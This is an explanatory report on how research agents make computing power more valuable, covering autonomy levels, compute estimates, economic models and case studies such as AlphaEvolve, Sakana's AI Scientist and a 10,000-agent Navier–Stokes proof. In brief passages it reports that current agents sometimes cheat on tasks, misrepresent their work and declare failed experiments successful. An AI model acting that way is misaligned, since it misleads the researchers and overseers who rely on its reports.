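# Autonomous AI Research and the Value of an Advantage in Computing Power

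## What is being automated, and what computing power is used for

Automated research is scientific work in which an AI system carries out steps that people would otherwise do, such as proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment or proving a theorem. A research agent is an AI system that works through the many steps of a research task with tools (a web search, a programming environment, sometimes a laboratory robot) without a person directing each step. Research agents run on computing power, or compute, which is the amount of calculation a company or country can do. It depends on how many chips the company or country has, how fast they are and how long they run. Because having more chips makes it possible to run more research agents, computing power may now matter for research in a way it did not before.

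Machines that do science are older than chatbots. DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s, worked out molecular structures from mass spectrometer readings. In the 2000s, a robot named Adam studied yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way, though he helped build it and so is not a neutral judge. Adam worked in one narrow domain. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to write text and code, made much more general research agents possible.

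### The steps of research

Research projects in most fields follow much the same steps. Researchers choose a question, read what others have found, form a hypothesis, design and run an experiment, analyse and check the results, and write them up, usually returning to earlier steps several times. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from the research institute Epoch AI, groups the work its interviewees described into six similar areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other work.

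Research "without humans" can mean something different at each step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) separates five questions: who picks the problem or the next action, who judges whether a result is new and sound, whether the system acts without approval of each step, whether it revises its hypothesis when results come in, and whether anyone discloses what the system did and where people stepped in.

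People almost always choose the research question, or at least narrow it with a topic, a code template or an earlier paper to build on. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 21 disclosed at least one point at which a person was involved, and at least one of the other three only reviews papers. Reading is easier to automate. An agent can search and summarise more papers than any person could, but LLMs also invent references, so somebody has to check them. Hypotheses are easy to generate, but it is hard to know which one deserves an experiment, because nobody can tell whether a hypothesis is true when it is proposed. Human and machine judges go by whether it looks new and plausible.

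The meaning of "without humans" is clearest for running experiments, at least on a computer. The agent writes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, and nobody approves each command. The agent also analyzes the results this way, up to the point of interpretation, where a correct calculation may still answer the wrong question.

A proof assistant, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows, can check work with no person present. So can a software test with a known right answer. Elsewhere, one LLM often grades another's work, which is much weaker evidence. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that automatically fed their results back into the next step. Only one of them, a materials-science platform that predates LLM agents, used an outside measurement to decide what to do next. An agent can also draft the paper, but people remain responsible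 for what the paper claims.

### How much people leave to the system

Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy, each with five or six levels, that put the boundaries between levels in different places. Four levels capture most of what the scales have in common.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Nearest levels on King's scale of 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Answers a single request, such as a search or a calculation | Everything else | 0 |
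| A delegated task | Completes one bounded stage and hands back the result | Supply the question and hypothesis, interpret the result | 1 |
| A whole project under human direction | Designs and runs experiments, analyses them and reports | Choose the goal, set limits, review | 2 to 4 |
| Self-chosen research | Finds a problem, decides that it matters and pursues it | Nothing within the process of discovery | 5 |

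*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses an office comparison. A manager tells a new employee to fix a broken export button, asks a more experienced one to find out why the network slows under heavy load, and lets the most senior one decide what the team should build next quarter.

A delegated research task might be a series of experiments or a standard data analysis. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) describes an arrangement in which scientists supply the direction and initial hypothesis, the agent completes its stage, and the scientists then take back control. An agent has more freedom when it is given a whole project. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematics and machine learning, the researcher starts with a question, a plan, and perhaps some failed attempts, then reads the agent's report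 from time to time and corrects its course.

Anthropic published a project of this kind in April 2026. Its agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The work took 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing power.

AI systems that choose their own research are still mostly a goal. King finds no existing system with the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist, and *AutoResearch AI* (2026) treats the upper levels of its scale as standards that few current systems meet. Anthropic rates its internal AI research on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human in the loop). As of August 2026, Anthropic had placed none of the work it measured at AL5, according to Mint's *AI's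 role in building AI surging?*.

A high level of autonomy does not mean that a system's research is good. King points out that a system with little freedom may make an important discovery, while a fully autonomous one may produce trivial or incorrect work. The autonomy labels are also rough. Ding and colleagues had a second coder rate ten systems from abstracts alone, and the two coders agreed on the level of autonomy for only half of them.

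### Research on AI and research that needs instruments

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides AI research into two jobs. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power. Nearly all of this work happens on a computer, and an agent can often change a program, run it and see from a score whether the change helped.

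Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, partly because it is digital and has many clear measures of success, and partly because AI companies have unmatched data on how they themselves work. The main exception is hardware. A better training method can be used almost at once, but a better chip takes years to put into use because it depends on factories and construction.

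Mathematics is about as digital as AI research because a proof needs no laboratory, unlike much of the work in biology, chemistry and materials science. In a self-driving laboratory, software picks each experiment, robots carry it out and the result determines the next choice, so the cycle can run without a person. But each experiment still has to wait for cells to grow or materials to react, and mistakes are more serious than in software because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce material.

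In many fields, even the best experts cannot reach an answer by reasoning alone and must see the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Toner and colleagues call this limit serial experimentation. Simulation shortens the wait in some fields, such as robotics, which already relies on it for many tasks, but nobody yet knows how far it will help elsewhere. Extra chips can therefore make more reasoning possible in any field, but they make more experiments possible mainly where the experiments run on computers.

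### Training, experiments and inference

AI companies use their chips in three main ways. Training compute produces a model that the company will release or use. Training a new chatbot may take thousands of chips three months or more. Experimental compute is for trial runs. To test whether a new training method helps, a researcher might train two small models, one with the method and one without, and compare them. Inference compute runs a finished model. When someone asks a chatbot to rewrite a letter, chips in a data centre calculate the reply piece by piece.

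A research agent uses inference compute whenever it works, and it also uses experimental compute if it launches its own trial runs. Each hour of chip time can go to only one of these uses, so a company has to divide its chip time between them.

Computing power is easier to measure than talent or ideas. The total number of calculations is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated speed, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ calculations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

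Chips are also expensive, and few companies can make them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, gathered figures from about 2025 in its essay *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. It puts the American company NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes an estimated 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, including those that NVIDIA and Google design. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. The price of a flagship NVIDIA chip had tripled in five years, after inflation, and the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled almost every year since 2019.

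### Algorithmic efficiency

The capability a developer can get from a given stock of chips also depends on its methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that reaching a given level of capability takes less training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress both as the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability at a fixed training compute budget.

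Estimates of the pace differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold gain per year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. If training a model takes 9,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in two years would take 1,000 chips at the threefold rate and two or three at the sixtyfold rate.

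The benefit of better methods depends partly on having more chips, because the total efficiency gain varies with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual improvements and found that most gave small gains that were the same at any scale. Together these came to less than a tenfold gain, roughly 10 per cent of the total improvement at 2023 levels of computing power. Other methods save more computing power as training runs get larger, so a developer with few chips cannot get their full benefit. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method one takes as the baseline.

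### The older case for computing power as a strategic resource

Before research agents were very useful, people called computing power a strategic resource because it let its owner train better models and serve them to more users. IAPS compares it with oil and steel production, as a resource that is scarce, concentrated in a few hands, open to government control, and valuable to both economies and armies. Its main evidence that governments can control access, if imperfectly, is American export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. Its evidence that computing power is valuable is the spending of AI companies and the link between training compute and scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), which had held for over a decade. OpenAI, by one press report, spent nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. The link with benchmark scores probably overstates the effect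 of compute somewhat, since larger training runs also tended to come later and use better methods.

One objection is that better methods can make up for having fewer chips. In late 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost. John Villasenor argued for the Brookings Institution that scarcity was pushing Chinese companies towards efficient methods, which would serve them well once China could make its own advanced chips. IAPS replies that developers use each gain in efficiency to build larger models and serve more users, and that no company sells its chips to become more inventive.

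The reply seems right about demand, but it does not establish how long a lead lasts. A rival that has a tenth of the leader's computing power and can copy its methods would reach the leader's present level after log 10 ÷ log g years, where g is the factor by which efficiency rises each year. That is about two years when g is 3 and about seven months when g is 60, or longer if some of the gains appear only in very large training runs. The leader will have advanced by then, but on the older case a computing advantage is still a lead in time that its owner has to keep renewing.

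All of this assumed that people did the research. A company that wanted more ideas had to hire more people, and it used its chips to train models and run the tests its staff thought of. IAPS ends with the possibility that computing power could be converted directly into many kinds of cognitive labour over the coming decade or decades. Anthropic, which sells such labour and so has an interest in the claim, says that writing code and running experiments already take almost no human time, though they still take computing power. It expects that under full automation the pace of AI development would depend on how much computing power the AI systems had and how fast they found more efficient methods. A company with more chips could then run more AI researchers as well as larger models, and those researchers might find ways to get more out of each chip.

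## Why automated research makes computing power more valuable

Research labour is the thinking and coding that research needs, whether people or research agents do it. The argument that automation makes computing power more valuable assumes that agents can do this work. An agent runs on a trained model, a file that its owner can copy, so a company can run as many agents at once as its inference compute allows. The company can then get research labour by buying computing power as well as by hiring. More research labour produces more research, so the company with more chips gets more done, even if its rival has a larger staff.

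Most of the dispute is about how much of the work agents can do and how much more research a company gets by running ten times as many of them.

### From hiring to copying

Agents already do a good deal of the labour in AI research, though people still have to do the rest. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete tasks in the field that take human experts hours or days, whereas the best systems in 2023 could complete only tasks that take seconds. But today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

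The value of extra chips depends heavily on how large the agents' share is. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large set of tasks. People can do any of them, agents can do a share α, and extra work on one task only partly makes up for too little work on another. However many agents a company runs, its research capacity then cannot exceed what its staff could do alone multiplied by

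(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how easily work on one replaces work on another. With the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 6 times the staff's own capacity when agents can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when they can do nine tenths.

Suppose two rival labs have equal staff. Lab A's chips can run agents equal to a hundred times its staff, and lab B's can run agents equal to ten times. Under Tadepalli's formula, A's research capacity is about 1.3 times B's if agents can do half the tasks, and about 6 times B's if they can do nine tenths. A computing advantage is therefore worth little while people still have to do much of the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) likewise makes the gain from AI depend on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and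 how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

The main difference between agents and staff is that agents can be copied. A second copy of an agent needs only chips to run on, while a new researcher needs years of training. Epoch AI's October 2025 essay *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* points out that nobody can double the human population in a year, but OpenAI's spending on compute more than doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025, from $6 billion to $13 billion. Agents also cost less on the tasks they can do. Epoch AI estimates that an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it, and $1 to $10 when OpenAI's model GPT-5 does the same job.

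*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year up to 2025, not far behind the 3.3-fold yearly growth in the stock of AI chips. So a shortage of people has not kept these companies small. But few people have the right experience, and a company that hires one usually takes them from another employer. If agents can do the same work, companies will compete for chips instead of people.

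### How many researchers a company's chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips one leading developer has today could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count this as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range from 2 million to 200 million.

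Epoch AI estimated the number of digital workers at 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It estimated how many tokens OpenAI generates a day in two ways. The first used press reports to put OpenAI's inference compute at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, an NVIDIA AI chip, which could generate 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second started from usage, which included about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day and use of the models by other companies' software, and gave about 20 trillion. The combined estimate was 19 trillion.

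It also used two figures for the number of tokens in a human working day. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which means the chips could run 80 million workers. The second is based on GPT-5, which typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. That reduces the number to between 2.4 million and 24 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by an estimate of how much calculation a human brain does, gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips.

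OpenAI could not put as many researchers to work today as these figures suggest. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI system as good as an expert researcher would need about as much compute to run as today's less capable systems. If it needed a hundred times as much, an estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to 200,000. Epoch AI's estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. Both estimates also assume that all of OpenAI's inference compute is available, though much of it is used to serve customers.

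A company that wants more automated researchers therefore has to buy more chips or take them from customers, experiments or training. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies report how they divide their computing power, because a shift towards internal inference, especially relative to inference for customers, could be a sign that agents are taking over research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any AI company spends on running models for its own research.

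The exact number of automated researchers matters less for a comparison between rivals, because a company with ten times the inference compute can run ten times as many copies of an agent, however much compute each copy needs. The number does matter for whether research labour would become so plentiful that something else limited research. Even the low estimates suggest that it could, given that Epoch AI puts the total staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers.

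### What a tenfold lead buys

The example that follows is an illustration with round numbers, not an estimate for any real company. Suppose that a lab's research output R depends on its research labour L and its experimental compute E in this way:

R = L^(1/3) × E^(2/3)

The exponents are elasticities, so one per cent more experimental compute, with the same staff, produces about two thirds of one per cent more research. Lab A has ten times the computing power of lab B.

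If the two labs have equal staff, A does 10^(2/3), or 4.6, times as much research as B. If B has three times A's staff, B's output rises by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, and A does only 3.2 times as much. B can partly make up for having fewer chips by hiring, but it would need a hundred times A's staff to match A's output.

If agents replace the staff at both labs, research labour comes from inference compute, K, and the formula becomes K^(1/3) × E^(2/3). Each lab has to divide its chips between agents and experiments. Under this formula, the best division is one third for agents and two thirds for experiments, whatever the size of the lab, so A has ten times as much of both as B. A therefore does 10^(1/3) × 10^(2/3) = 10 times as much research. B's larger staff no longer helps, because staff no longer limit the work at either lab.

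The result depends on how much experimental compute mattered before automation. If compute's elasticity is 0.9 and labour's is 0.1, A already does 7.9 times as much research as B with equal staff, and automation raises this to 10 times.

| A's research output relative to B's | Elasticity of experimental compute: 2/3 | Elasticity of experimental compute: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal staff | 4.6 | 7.9 |
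| B has three times A's staff | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Agents replace the staff at both labs | 10 | 10 |

Automation multiplies A's lead over an equally staffed B by 2.2 in the first column and by less than 1.3 in the second. The increase is smaller in the second column because computing already accounts for most of the cost of research there, which leaves little human labour for chips to replace.

Company spending gives a rough idea of which column is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company gets as much research as it can for its money, the elasticity of each input equals its share of spending. (If an extra dollar on chips produced more research than an extra dollar on salaries, the company would move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar produced the same amount of research on either.) They cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost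 of training models, which fits the first column. The press report that OpenAI spent nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries would fit the second, but only if all of that compute went into research, and OpenAI also uses compute to serve customers.

### When experiments hold research back

The formula above may be too optimistic in implying that enough research labour can make up for any shortage of experimental compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection before arguing against it: researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, experiments need chips, and past a certain point, adding more agents to design them does not help.

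Economists describe inputs that need each other with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights on labour and experimental compute, it is

R = [½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, so more of one adds little without more of the other. A common example is ρ = −0.4, which gives an elasticity of about 0.7. For convenience, both inputs are measured relative to their current levels, so L = 1 and E = 1 today, which makes R = 1 as well.

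Suppose that experimental compute stays at 1 while agents add more and more labour. When labour is ten times as large, the term L^(−0.4) falls from 1 to 0.40, and research goes 2.4 times as fast as today. When labour is a hundred times as large, the term falls to 0.16, and research goes 3.9 times as fast. As labour grows without limit, the term approaches zero and only the second term is left, so adding agents can make research at most (½)^(−2.5), or 5.7, times as fast as today.

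Doubling the compute used for experiments doubles the ceiling on research to 11.3, and ten times as much raises it to 57. Near the ceiling, one per cent more experimental compute produces one per cent more research, compared with half of one per cent at the starting point, because a shortage of labour was also limiting research there.

Lab A's tenfold advantage in experimental compute therefore becomes more valuable here too. With equal staff at both labs, A at first does only 2.4 times as much research as B, because its staff cannot make full use of the extra chips. When both labs have all the labour they can use, A does 10 times as much. Automation raises the value of computing power under both formulas, partly because chips supply labour in the first, and because labour becomes so abundant in the second that experiments are the scarce input. If the second formula is right, research as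 a whole also speeds up much less than talk of millions of automated researchers suggests.

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 2 when ρ is −1, 32 when ρ is −0.2, and more than 1,000 when ρ is −0.1. The figure of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing, and Forethought doubts that it applies to AI research. Such studies mostly observe small changes in the ratio of workers to equipment, while automation could change it many thousandfold. They also don't measure the effect of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. Forethought expects a value between −0.2 and 0, a judgement based largely on what AI researchers say they could do with abundant labour. The one attempt to measure substitution within AI companies was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

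Forethought also argues that the formula should count experiments rather than computing power, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms do not allow more of these. But the number of such experiments that the world's chips can support has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. If these large experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and Forethought holds that it did not.

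The reply is reasonable, although training runs and research staff were growing over the same years, which may have hidden some of the effect. It also applies more to how fast any one lab does research than to the gap between two labs. If both labs have the more efficient algorithms, both run more experiments, and Lab A still runs ten times as many as the other.

### More agents or better ones

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) starts by assuming that a company would use spare chips to run more copies of its AI researchers. The computing power needed to run a model was falling about tenfold each year, and inference compute was growing by a factor of 2.5 or more, so the number of AI researchers could grow about 25-fold a year. The paper describes this as a likely underestimate of the growth in research effort, because the company could instead choose to run fewer but smarter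 models, or give each one longer to think.

A large number of weak researchers may not add up to a strong one. Tadepalli objects to models of research that simply add up units of labour, because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If AI agents cannot do what the best researchers do, running more of them would not replace those researchers. The company would need a better model, and more computing power would help with that too, because the company could use it for training.

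Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to compare the two. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. In the estimates they use, one extra point is worth about 16 to 35 per cent more agents. They also cite a relationship in which ten times the training compute adds about 15 points. Together, these figures imply that ten times the training compute would be worth roughly 9 to 90 times as many agents.

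The range is wide. Cunningham and colleagues say that the exchange rate between quality and quantity is out of date and combines results from two studies that used different tasks and models, so it is weak evidence. It still suggests that agent quality matters, which the worked example leaves out by assuming that both labs run equally good agents. If lab A also used its larger stock of chips to train better agents, its lead in research could be more than tenfold.

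Longer thinking may also reduce the need for experiments, because an agent can use extra inference compute to study finished experiments more closely or predict which new ones are worth running. *TasteVal* (2026) tested Anthropic's model Opus 5.0 as a researcher at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort, and then in a setup that made it think even more. The model used its experimental compute more efficiently at each step. The last setup was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary maximum effort and cost 53 per cent more, but the 95 per cent interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so that final step may have brought no gain. If the overall pattern holds, inference compute can replace some experimental compute, and the ceiling in the previous formula is less rigid than it looks.

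### Copies that repeat each other's work

Research does not grow in proportion to labour and experiments, although this report has so far assumed that ten times as much of both gives ten times the research. That assumption roughly fits factories, since a second factory can make more of the same goods and people will want those too. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams could do the same work, and the second copy of a discovery would be worth almost nothing.

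Economic models usually account for duplicated research with an exponent. If progress is proportional to the amount of research raised to the power 0.5, ten times as many agents and experiments produce only 3.2 times the progress. In the first worked example, this reduces A's lead after automation from 10 to 3.2, and its lead with equal human staff from 4.6 to 2.2. Duplication makes every computing advantage smaller, but automation still increases the advantage.

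Trammell thinks that even this is too optimistic, because under such a formula enough researchers could produce any amount of progress at any speed. He gives the example of a project to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the project, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later, because someone has to identify an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. So at any given time there is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, and researchers beyond that limit add nothing. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for tools that raise the limit by making work easier to divide and combine, such as a good simulator that would let the engineers test many changes at once.

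Trammell sees two causes in AI research. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments at once without making any of them finish sooner. Second, agents have to make different plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. This second problem may be worse for copies of one model than for people, because the copies share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

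Agents also have the advantage that they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time increase in the number that can work together when agents replace people. With effort, developers might eventually make teams of agents that think more diversely than human teams.

In small tests of current agents, adding more agents did not always help, and progress slowed with time. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compared single agents with groups of four working in parallel on four tasks. The groups did better on three of them, and on one optimisation problem their average best score was 21 per cent higher. On the fourth task, improving the training of a small chatbot, the extra agents brought no gain. In the second half of the budget, the groups' average best score on the optimisation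 problem rose by only 1.2 per cent.

Letting agents communicate does not reliably prevent them from duplicating work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes and results while they rewrote a software library in a lower-level language. Within 13 minutes, two of them had built the same two features from equivalent starting points, and the second versions did not improve the best score. The first time, neither agent could yet see the other's attempt. The second time, one agent had announced what it was doing, but the other would have had to reread the right note to find out.

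A single agent can have trouble with parallel work too. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave agents a tool for launching several experiments at once. The agents spent their time fixing coordination failures instead of testing more ideas, and they got worse results than when they ran experiments one after another.

These tests involve at most a handful of agents, and their scores are not in units of research progress, so they cannot be used to estimate the exponent for a company running millions of agents. Some of the failures also look fixable. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, teams whose agents communicated and periodically discarded their working history finished 15 per cent ahead of ordinary parallel agents on one task. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat work. He says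 hardly anyone has studied the question.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes a stricter view. It argues from a theoretical model that routine work, such as tuning and code optimisation, can be split among many agents, but that new insights come one after another, so extra agents do not help with them. A system that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could still fit a year of such insights into a few days. If the paper is right, faster chips would matter more than additional ones for the most original research. The claim is hard to accept in full, since people often pursue different ideas at the same time and only some of them succeed, but it identifies a kind of work for which more agents may be a poor substitute for faster ones.

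If lab B can already run as many agents as anyone knows how to coordinate, lab A gains nothing by running ten times as many. To benefit from its extra chips, lab A would have to train better models or run more and larger experiments.

### Better methods and shared results

Halving the computing power an agent needs increases a lab's supply of research labour as much as doubling its inference chips. Such savings have been large. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance, across five benchmarks, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, though cheaper hardware probably accounts for part of the fall.

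If both labs adopt the same methods, however, both can run more agents and the ratio between them stays at ten. Better methods make up for B's missing chips only while A lacks those methods. If B alone found a way to run its agents with a thirteenth of the computing power, its research output in the first worked example would be multiplied by 13^(1/3), or 2.4, and A's lead would fall from 10 to 4.3. To remove the rest of the lead, B would also need a way to run experiments with much less computing power.

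Discoveries also spread from the leader to its rivals. Lab A may produce ten times as much research as B, but each result gives A an advantage only until B learns of it or finds it independently. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are about four months behind the best closed ones. That estimate compares finished models, and knowledge of methods may spread faster or slower. If B could copy each of A's discoveries four months later, A's extra research would keep its methods four months ahead, and B would still have only a tenth as many chips to use them on.

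## Research done by AI in mathematics and computer science

More computing power leads to more research only if agents can produce new and correct results. Most of the evidence that they can do this comes from mathematics and computer science, where an agent can often test its work by running a program or a proof assistant. The cases vary a lot in how much people contributed, how well the results were checked, and how much computing power was used.

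### Searching for better programs

Google DeepMind announced a system called AlphaEvolve in 2025. A user writes a rough program for some task, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores any attempt. AlphaEvolve then runs a loop by itself. In each round, it shows a language model some of the better programs found so far and asks it for a change. It runs and scores the changed program, and keeps it as a possible starting point for later rounds if it did well.

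AlphaEvolve relies entirely on a scoring program to check its answers, so it is useful only for problems where someone can write one. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known answer on about three quarters and improved on it for about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

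Some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries saved computing power at Google. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity, and a faster routine cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent. Such savings are worth more to a company with more chips, but they do not widen its lead once a rival learns the same methods.

### From an idea to a finished paper

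No scoring program can tell whether a research paper is any good. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, nevertheless tries to automate every step from the idea to the review. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe two versions, one that extends a program supplied by a person and one that writes its own from scratch. The second works like this:

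1. A person names a broad theme. The system writes short research proposals, each with a hypothesis and a planned experiment, and searches the literature so that it can drop ideas too close to existing work.
2. It writes code for a basic version of the experiment, gets it to run, and tunes the settings.
3. It carries out the main experiments and then ablations, which change or remove one component of a method at a time to find out what each contributes. At every stage it tries several versions of the code in parallel, each for up to an hour, repairs some of those that crash, and develops the ones that a language model rates as most promising.
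4. A model that can read images criticises the graphs, and the system writes the paper, looking up references as it goes.
5. An Automated Reviewer, also built on a language model, scores the paper as a conference referee would.

A run typically takes between several hours and a little over 15. With the organisers' permission, the researchers submitted three of the resulting papers to a workshop on ideas that had not worked, held at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging above the acceptance threshold. The other two scored below the threshold. The researchers withdrew all three, as planned, but the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper.

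Nobody edited the code or text of these papers, but at each stage the researchers kept the most promising outputs, judging whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, alongside others and at a greater total cost. That is fair, but research is not fully automated if an expert has to pick out the good papers. The workshop also had a fairly low bar, accepting 70 per cent of submissions compared with 32 per cent at the main conference. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

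Yamada and colleagues also report that the papers get better with newer models and with more computing power per paper. This would be important evidence for the value of chips, but the scores come from the Automated Reviewer, which is about as accurate overall as human referees but much more lenient. It accepted about half of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. In an earlier experiment where two human committees judged the same papers, each accepted about 17 per cent of the papers the other had rejected. A lenient reviewer can still detect improvement, but some of that improvement may be in qualities that only language models score highly.

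*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes all four of the project's attempts to produce a machine learning paper with six agents, each responsible for a stage of the work. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper that got into Agents4Science 2025, an experimental venue that required AI systems as first authors. Both people and AI systems reviewed it. The agents tended to fall back on defaults from their training data, drift from the plan when an experiment ran into trouble, and lose track of earlier work on long tasks. They also declared success when an experiment had obviously failed. Running more agents like these would produce more papers, but also more false claims that someone would have to catch.

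### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under these equations. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which OpenAI published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof that it can. The fluid in the proof starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official problem statement allows.

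People chose the problem and steered the search. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave groups of agents different versions of the question, so some tried to prove that the equations always behave well and others tried to prove the opposite. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the new solution, and switched them to a more fully trained version of the model when it became available. They also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

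The group of agents that found the proof had about 10,000 working at once. They could run code, consult a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a proof assistant, and verify it.

This group is much larger than the handful of agents in the tests of parallel work described earlier, and it produced something of value. It is unclear whether 1,000 agents would have done as well.

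The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, although it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said the field was already close to an answer. So the agents had a good problem and some reason to think it could be solved. Even so, by OpenAI's account, a company with chips to spare went from a rumour to a proof in less than a week, on a problem that specialists had worked on for years. A rival with a tenth of the chips might have had to choose between this problem and its other work.

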